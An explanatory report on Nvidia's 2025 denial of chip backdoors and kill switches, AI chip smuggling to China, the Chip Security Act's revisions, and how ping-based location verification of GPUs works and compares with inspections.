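# Nvidia's "no backdoors, no kill switches" position and the dispute over AI chip location verification

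## What led to Nvidia's August 2025 statement

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, published a statement in August 2025 saying that its products contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote it under pressure from two governments. Members of the US Congress wanted a way to check where exported AI chips are, because smugglers were moving large numbers of them into China. China's internet regulator treated those proposals as a danger to Chinese users and summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), by the news service MLex, described the statement as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. The dispute has continued, and by 30 November 2026 Nvidia required AI cloud companies outside the United States to run software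 that tracks its chips.

### The chips and the export controls

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but this ability also suits the arithmetic in neural networks. Data-center GPUs are large, expensive versions installed in racks of servers, and AI companies link thousands of them to train and run their models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. The H200 and B200 are faster successors, and the H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules.

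Those rules date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips as a class. BIS widened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A company needs a license to send a chip above certain performance limits to China, and for years BIS almost never granted one, under what the law firm Fenwick describes as a "presumption of denial." In April 2025 the Commerce Department extended the license requirement to the H20, then reversed course in July, about two weeks before the Chinese summons. China was a large market for Nvidia, accounting for $17 billion, or 13%, of its sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

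The rules have kept changing. Since January 2026 BIS has judged license applications for H200-class chips case by case. In May 2026 it confirmed that the license requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad, including their foreign subsidiaries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have also needed a license for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires a license for any destination if the exporter knows the chips will go into a data center that rents Chinese companies a large amount of computing power, with the threshold set at the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s.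 Such renting was generally legal before the rule. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a GPU can stay where its license allows while a customer in Shanghai uses it remotely.

### How chips reach China, and how many

Diversion means moving an exported chip to a destination or user that the rules forbid. The way Nvidia sells its chips makes diversion fairly easy. The company designs chips that other firms manufacture, mostly outside the United States, and it often does not deal with the final user. A server maker builds the chip into a machine, a distributor buys the machine, and a reseller passes it on. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each of these sales gives smugglers an opportunity.

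The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described two likely smuggling routes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, order in bulk from server makers or the chip designer, and re-export part of the stock. Some sellers crudely disguised servers by relabeling them as tea or toys.

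American prosecutors allege a very large case of the second pattern, accusing employees of the server maker Super Micro of steering $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that sent many of them on to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that the reported buyer, a Bangkok firm, would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-center capacity to run the servers, while all of Thailand has a few hundred. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is less clear. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, but when Nvidia audited the company, it could find only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

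Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. CNAS estimated about 140,000 for 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CSET cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. Because many of the chips were newer models, Epoch also converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing power. That comes to 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

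Epoch reached these numbers in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted the total for false allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market vendors in China by the likely volume each one sells. The two results overlap, which gives them some support. But the detection rate used in the first method is close to a guess (Epoch's median is 25%, drawn partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud). The second follows the CNAS method, so agreement between Epoch and CNAS is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. Megaspeed alone makes up 111,000 of the 282,000. If Nvidia's later count is right, the documented total shrinks by more than a third, though Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

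Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on informants. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese procurement documents and Southeast Asian shipping data to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, plus 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. These figures are far smaller than Epoch's, but Kondi counted only chips that the documents mention by name.

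Nvidia has played down chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of diversion, and the company has since called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", a phrase that Tom's Hardware put in the headline of *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description is not absurd on a global scale, since Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But export controls exist to limit China's computing power, and the same chips would make up about a third of that.

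The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited means of catching chip smugglers. It relies on license records, trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional visits to buyers abroad, and its total budget in 2025 was $191 million. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). This gap led to proposals to get that information from the chips themselves.

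### Backdoors, kill switches and location checks

Three terms recur in the dispute, and both Nvidia's critics and its defenders sometimes run them together.

A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a device's normal security. Someone who knows of it could read the device's data or take control of it without the owner's consent. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. It need not be hidden or expose any data. Location verification is any method of checking where an exported chip is, from an inspector walking through a data center to a signal that the chip sends. It produces a report, and an official decides how to respond. By itself, it does not give anyone access to the data a chip processes or stop the chip from running.

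One product could combine location verification, a backdoor and a kill switch. A badly made location feature could contain a flaw that lets an attacker in, and a government that receives location reports might later want the power to switch off chips in the wrong place. These arguments about risk and future policy need their own evidence, because reporting its country does not by itself give a chip a backdoor.

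### Proposals to write the rules into hardware

Hardware-enabled governance means using features of AI chips to check or enforce rules about who uses them, where and how. Researchers had worked on the idea for some time before Congress took it up, and had proposed controls ranging from light to heavy.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had put one of the lighter proposals, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, online by May 2024. The paper favored timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. This is far less precise than satellite positioning, but harder to fake and good enough to tell one country from another. The institute thought software alone could do this on chips in the near future, at fairly low cost, and suggested pairing it with a central registry of chips. CNAS took up the idea in June 2025, proposing that, as a condition of importing chips,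 owners outside the United States periodically prove that the chips were not in China.

Other work went further. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) argued for secure modules on AI chips that could enforce export conditions, and pointed out that much of the necessary technology already exists on widely used chips. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research institute RAND, described "offline licensing", in which a chip runs only while it holds a valid license and the owner must obtain a new one when that expires. The licensing authority could then stop a chip by declining to renew its license, without sending a shutdown command. For the owner the effect is much the same as a kill switch, and this is the part of the research that gives some basis to the Chinese worry and Nvidia's slogan.

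On 5 May 2025, Reuters reported in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wanted the Commerce Department to write rules within six months for tracking chips to confirm that they are where their licenses allow, and for preventing unlicensed chips from booting up. Foster, who once worked as a particle physicist and has designed chips, said the tracking technology was available and largely built into Nvidia's chips already. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Two people who knew Google's operations said the company was already tracking its own AI chips across its data centers. Blocking the boot process would be more complex, and Foster said only that it was time to begin detailed discussions with chip makers about it. Nvidia, which had said publicly that it could not track its products after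 sale, declined to comment.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, one of the researchers behind the CNAS work, argued that knowing which country a chip was in would help BIS separate chips that were very likely not smuggled from those that deserved a closer look. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress the same month, addressed location checks, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan told federal agencies to explore them too.

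### China's summons and what followed

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the notice in English. The regulator wrote that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light. To support this, it said that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features on exported chips, and that experts in the US AI field had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the vulnerability and backdoor risks in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

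The CAC published no evidence in its notice. It described no particular flaw, reported no test, and named neither the lawmakers nor the experts. The wording differs slightly between versions. Geopolitechs has the chips "exposed" as having serious problems, while the English report from Xinhua, the official news agency, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), has them "alleged" to pose serious risks. The claim about tracking matches what Foster had told Reuters in May. The claim about shutdown is weaker. Researchers had written that chips contain many of the parts such a control would need, but that does not mean the H20 had a working remote switch, and Foster had treated the boot restriction as something still to be designed.

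The same evening, an Nvidia spokesperson told the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, that "there are no 'backdoors' in Nvidia's chips" and that the chips give nobody a means of remote access or control. The reply did not mention location. Reber's post followed within a week. Comments from Washington complicated Nvidia's denial. On 5 August, Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quoted a senior official on possible "software or physical changes" to chips for better tracking.

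Under the three data and security laws that the CAC cited, a summons is only a demand for explanations and carries no penalty. Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure in China then had to remove its products.

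In the few weeks up to 12 August, possibly starting before the summons, Chinese authorities also sent notices to a range of companies advising against the H20, most firmly for government and national security work, as Bloomberg Government reported in *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China later restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. China probably had other motives besides security. American officials had just publicly called the H20 outdated and said that selling it would slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and doubts about the chip in China rose sharply afterwards. In September regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antimonopoly law, but Chan (2025), in *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*, traced that to conditions on its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which are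 unrelated to chip security.

In mid-August, after Nvidia's post, a Reuters report seemed to support the Chinese suspicions. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to the account quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The shipments included products from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD. The trackers were separate devices that investigators added to selected shipments, and they could follow a shipment only while they stayed with it. They were not part of any chip's design, so the report does not contradict Nvidia's denial, which concerned the chips. Even so, this distinction may not have reassured buyers in China who feared American tracking.

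## What the post argues and how researchers answered

Nvidia's short post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which David Reber published on 5 August 2025, is almost entirely about built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely "without user knowledge and consent". Reber wrote that some "pundits and policymakers" want to require kill switches or other such controls, and that some people suspect they already exist. He answered that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." The post offers no test results or outside audit to show that they do not, and the rest of it argues that they should not.

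### The arguments in the post

Reber begins with the machines that use GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and supercomputers. If every chip had a remote shutdown control, anyone who held or stole the means to trigger it could stop many of these machines at once. Security engineers call this a single point of failure. Reber contrasts it with "defense in depth", which means layering several safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. This is a strong objection to a universal shutdown control, and the supporters of location checks who answered Nvidia did not dispute it.

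Reber also argues that established law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them, though he names no statute. His example is Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in ordinary processors that became public in January 2018 and let programs read memory they should not have been able to reach. Chip makers and software companies hurried to release fixes. But those flaws were accidents, and the response shows that governments and companies repair mistakes they learn of. It doesn't settle whether a government may require a feature that everyone knows about. To settle that, Reber needs to show that such a feature would itself be a vulnerability, and his evidence is the Clipper chip.

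The National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip, and the US government introduced it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls so that only the government could listen in. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of it. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chip then sent a 128-bit block along with the encrypted speech. The block held the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's secret key, plus the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number used to check that the rest is valid). Investigators with legal authority could read the serial number, collect both halves of that chip's key, decrypt the temporary key and listen to the call.

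In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. The receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the block passed the checksum, but a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The call was still encrypted just as strongly, but the block held nothing investigators could use.

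The flaw Blaze found let users escape government access while appearing to comply, but it did not help anyone eavesdrop. The closest equivalent for a location check would be a smuggler making a chip in Shenzhen pass for one in Malaysia, so the flaw is better evidence that location checks could fail than that they would harm honest owners. Other parts of the Clipper story support Reber's argument better. A thief who obtained both halves of an escrowed key could have listened to private conversations. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and a foreign company has even less reason than an American one to buy a chip to which the US government holds a key.

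In his last argument, Reber responds to people who cite "find my phone" and "remote wipe" as models for controls on GPUs. He writes that those are "optional software features, controlled by the user", while a kill switch wired into a chip is permanent and beyond the user's control. He compares the kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. This comparison applies to a device that can disable a chip, but it has little bearing on one that reports which country the chip is in.

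The post never mentions location verification, although that was the main demand of the bill then before Congress. Reber does approve of open software for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and updates, provided it runs with the user's "knowledge and consent". A location report from software the customer had agreed to run would meet that standard. It is less clear whether a compulsory check would, because buyers would know about it but could refuse only by not buying the chip. A check that owners could freely switch off would do little against smugglers, unless officials treated a missing report as a warning sign.

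### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), with nearly identical terms, later that month. Both bills would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that covered chips have "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. These could use software, firmware (the low-level software built into a device), hardware or physical security. Export license holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

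The bills identified covered products by export classification number, mainly the numbers for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Later versions narrowed this to products for AI data centers. The bill would therefore not cover the game consoles and casino machines on Reber's list of places where GPUs run.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the revised bill's main provisions and compares them with the original. The revised bill lists several acceptable mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and ping-based location verification, the bill's term for timing a chip's responses to a trusted server. The Commerce Department decides which to require. The campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, points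 out in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that audits would suit data centers with no outside network connection.

Huizenga rewrote the bill again in June 2026 and offered the new version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares the three texts.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
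|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and proposed rules after 270 |
| What a mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Reliably verify whether the chip has been illegally diverted | The same, to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Required | Required, under a Commerce rule | Commerce's rule "may include" it |
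| Further mechanisms after a later study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Most of these changes make the bill less strict. The June amendment also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness, among other conditions, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Under the amendment, the bill cannot be read to make Commerce require a location check that involves physical changes to hardware. Rehman, who has no legal training, assumes that industry pressure produced the longer deadlines, and complains that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived. This criticism is the opposite of Nvidia's, since it suggests that the bill may require too little.

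### The kill-switch clause

The clause most relevant to Reber's post appears in a revised draft of the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dated 15 July, three weeks before the post. Neither of the bills introduced in May 2025 contains it. Under the clause, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that undermine its cybersecurity. (Geofencing would let a chip work only inside a permitted area.) After the post, Huizenga offered a tidied version, dated 29 August, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025).

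So Congress did not add the clause in answer to Reber. It is unknown whether Nvidia had seen the July draft. The point was certainly under discussion by 18 July, when the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) predicted that opponents might misrepresent the bill as a call for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. The think tank's essay names both controls in the clause, which suggests that people outside Congress knew of the new wording, or at least of the worry behind it. But anyone who looked up the introduced bill on the day of Reber's post would have found no such clause.

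The clause is also weaker than the bill's supporters make it sound. It prevents anyone from reading the act as an order for Commerce to impose a kill switch, but it does not make kill switches illegal. The June 2026 amendment adds that nothing in the section limits Commerce's other enforcement powers, so the department would keep any authority it already has over the design of exported chips.

### How the bill's supporters replied

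The fullest reply to Nvidia is *The Chip Security Act*, from the campaign arm Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It quotes Nvidia's slogan and answers, "Neither do we." It argues that ping-based verification would give nobody hidden access to a chip and could not slow it, stop it, or reveal what it was computing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also concludes that neither ping-based verification nor the bill requires a kill switch or a backdoor.

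The researchers are right on the central point, because Reber argued against controls that disable chips or give outsiders secret access, while the bill asks for a way to detect that a chip has been diverted. A reader could accept every argument in the post and still support the bill. Nvidia's objection also did not rest on feasibility. According to the Action Fund, the company has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". In November 2026, Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, who co-leads the House bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

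In response to the Clipper comparison, the Action Fund says that ping-based verification needs no new hardware, that it cannot read the owner's data, and that companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper used secret algorithms. The difference in data access matters most, since Clipper existed to give the government access to private conversations. The hardware point applies only to ping-based verification, and the bill as introduced would also have allowed Commerce to require hardware.

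The fund overstates the bill's protections when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause says only that the bill does not require certain mechanisms, and it does not mention backdoors or spyware. The fund also omits the word "optional" from the start of Reber's phrase when it quotes Nvidia as writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The omission matters because a check that the law requires is not optional in the way that "find my phone" is.

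The fund's answer on privacy has a similar gap. It says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that government surveillance is therefore not a concern. Yet the bill, from its first version to the June 2026 amendment, allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip and to make companies supply the information. Commerce need not use that power, and the record would not show what a chip was computing. Still, the power gives foreign customers a better reason to worry about American monitoring than Reber's parking-brake comparison does. The word "spyware" in Nvidia's slogan comes closest to this worry, but Reber makes no separate argument about spyware.

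The Foundation for American Innovation wonders whether companies like Nvidia oppose location checks because they fear what the checks would find, but it offers no evidence of this motive. Transformer's simpler explanation is that Nvidia sees talk of backdoors or tracking as a threat to overseas customers' trust, and so to its sales. This fits the timing of the post, which came days after the Chinese summons. Reber names neither China nor the bill, but his denial of backdoors and kill switches responds far more directly to the Chinese accusation than to Congress.

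### Nvidia's strongest answer

The idea of disabling chips came up before Nvidia's post, in RAND's offline licensing proposal and Foster's boot restriction. The bill as introduced contained neither measure, but it ordered the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the department found such a method appropriate, it would have had to require it on exported chips within two years of completing the study.

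The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reads this passage as covering deliberate slowdowns and kill switches. This is reasonable, since it is hard to see what else modifying the functionality of a smuggled chip would mean. So when Reber wrote his post, the bill on the public record did not require a kill switch but gave Commerce a way to require one. It is therefore too strong to claim that his post rebuts something nobody in Congress wanted.

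Congress has steadily narrowed that route over 13 months of revisions to the bill. By 29 August 2025 the bill no longer included the study of modifying chips, and by March 2026 it allowed Commerce to require later additions ("may"), where the original had obliged it to ("shall"). The June 2026 amendment still has Commerce study any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, and a future administration could try to use that wording to justify a shutdown control. It would have to overcome the kill-switch clause or rely on other legal powers, and Nvidia would have to build a new function, because timing a chip's replies cannot turn the chip off.

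Location checks could also lead to looser export rules. Every version of the bill calls for Commerce to consider relaxing controls on chips with security mechanisms, and supporters argue that better tracking would let American companies sell to more countries. In his post, Reber does not weigh that possible gain against the loss of trust he predicts.

### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Huizenga crediting "industry feedback" and help from the administration, which lends some support to Rehman's guess about how the bill softened. The day before the vote, FDD Action, the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, assured members in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the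 required mechanisms would not affect how chips function. Chip industry associations had opposed the bill since the summer of 2025.

Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that by July 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the NDAA, and that Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA by mid-October.

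Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed three chip measures on 3 December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's description of this as the first sign of his support. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Faisal writes that one measure, the Chip Security Act, would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which matches the choice of mechanisms in the 2026 texts. Another would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, the generation that includes the B200, to China for at least 18 months, and the third would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs all three, wants exported chips "tagged so we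 can tell what country" they go to.

As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defense bill, so it was unclear whether the kill-switch clause and the optional reporting duty would survive. Bloomberg reported that they might release it within days.

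## How a chip's location can be checked, and the security risks

Ping-based location verification, one of the methods that the Chip Security Act would accept, uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to estimate its location. It relies on the speed-of-light limit and on recent AI chips' ability to prove their identity.

That proof of identity is called attestation. Each chip leaves the factory with its own secret key, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed a message without learning the secret key. A trusted execution environment protects the signing. It is an isolated part of the processor that shields keys and data even from the machine's own operating system. Companies already use attestation to check that a rented GPU is genuine before sending it private data. Intel, for example, runs a service that does this for Nvidia's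 H100 and B200 (Intel, 2026).

### Timing the reply

The check begins at a landmark server, a trusted server at a known place.

1. The server generates a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops timing when the reply arrives, then uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed the right number.

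Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance. Only the server's clock matters, so an owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

The signal has to reach the chip and come back, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the signal can have traveled at most 3,000 km, which puts the chip within 1,500 km. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds even at that speed. Light in optical fiber travels at roughly two-thirds of its vacuum speed, a figure that *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses to set tighter limits. At the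 fiber speed, the same reply puts the chip within 1,000 km.

Real replies take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables bend, routers queue traffic and the chip needs time to compute a signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum distance calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer, because the signal still has to travel the full distance.

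A slow reply therefore proves little. A 40-millisecond reply to Singapore shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km, a range that includes Malaysia and nearly all of China. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line. Timing can confirm that a chip is inside a permitted area, but if it doesn't, that is only a reason to investigate.

### From distances to a location

A single reply places the chip somewhere inside a circle on the map. The 1,500 km circle around Singapore contains both Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok. If a second server, in Kuala Lumpur, got a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 450 km of that city, which excludes Bangkok. Adding more servers shrinks the area where all the circles overlap.

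IAPS has outlined a full system for checking a chip's location. A GPU is not built to manage internet connections, so the ordinary processor in the same machine would handle them and pass along messages that only the GPU can sign. Once one server had authenticated the chip, others in the region would ping it too, typically 20 times each. Every server would keep only its fastest result, because congestion can only lengthen the delay.

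The servers would also ping one another across known distances to measure how delay relates to distance on local networks. They would use those measurements to set a maximum distance for each delay that holds in about 95% of cases. This limit narrows the chip's possible location far more than one based on the speed of light, but it is a statistical estimate and will sometimes be wrong. For instance, some internet providers send domestic traffic abroad and back, which makes a nearby chip look distant. IAPS would therefore compare results over hours or days and flag only chips with consistently suspicious readings.

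Earlier research suggests that such a system could usually place a machine within about 100 km. IAPS cites one test in Europe with 80 landmark servers and another in the United States with 450. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024), which reports the American test, reached that accuracy across a large part of the area it covered, but it located internet addresses rather than AI chips. CSET's figure is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses 50 miles (80 km). Any of these would be precise enough to show whether a chip was in Malaysia or China.

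The signed reply identifies the chip and shows roughly where it is and that it is switched on. It does not reveal the street address, the model the chip is training, or the customer paying for it. This protects honest users but limits what regulators can find out. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Its broader claim, that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, applies less to a system that only needs to confirm the chip's country periodically.

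### Tests on Nvidia chips

The method has been demonstrated at least once on Nvidia H100s. The demonstration used the chips' existing attestation feature and, as Transformer reported, ran its landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service for running programs in Google's data centers. It therefore needed no purpose-built network. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites the demonstration and says the method can achieve country-level precision without hardware changes. Neither account gives a measured error for the H100s. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but it does not show how often a worldwide system would locate chips correctly.

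Alpay and Alpay give measured errors for other Nvidia GPUs. They timed connections between 30 distant reference points and a rented GPU that was supposed to be in Sofia. The tightest limit placed the GPU within 3,168 km of a reference point, and the timings could not rule out Reykjavik. For a rented B200, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was within 79 km, given the speed of signals in fiber. Together, 168 devices placed it within 44 km of its stated data center, after the researchers discarded one whose registered location was plainly wrong. They placed an older V100, which had fewer devices nearby, within 270 km.

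Accuracy thus depends heavily on having a server close to the chip. These results also cover only the network half of the problem, because Alpay and Alpay timed the machine's internet connection and identified the GPU separately, from tiny timing patterns in its memory. They did not use a signed reply from the GPU.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). "Infeasible" is hard to defend after these tests, though "untested" is fairer if it refers to scale, since a trial on a few GPUs provides little evidence about false alarms among hundreds of thousands.

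### How timing compares with inspections

The most detailed comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in October 2026. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they reviewed five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks. To qualify, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

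Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Satellite positioning signals, for example, are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake.

Physical inspections can fail too. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled inspectors by putting manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to replace machines already sent to China, and by having one defendant pose as an assistant from the data center's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, as well as reading its labels. They rate short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips for inspection as highly effective, whereas CSET found mail-in inspections not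 secure enough.

CSET then compared the costs of its two qualifying methods, ping-based checks and physical inspections. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. These are modeled results that depend on assumptions about how smugglers would respond. CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of physical inspections. A server can check every connected chip repeatedly, and inspectors can find out what happened to any that stop responding.

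A worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers, according to CSET figures in the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*. IAPS has estimated 100 to 500, at about $25,000 each per year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a small fraction of BIS's 2025 budget. This total excludes the cost of investigating suspicious results, which could easily be larger.

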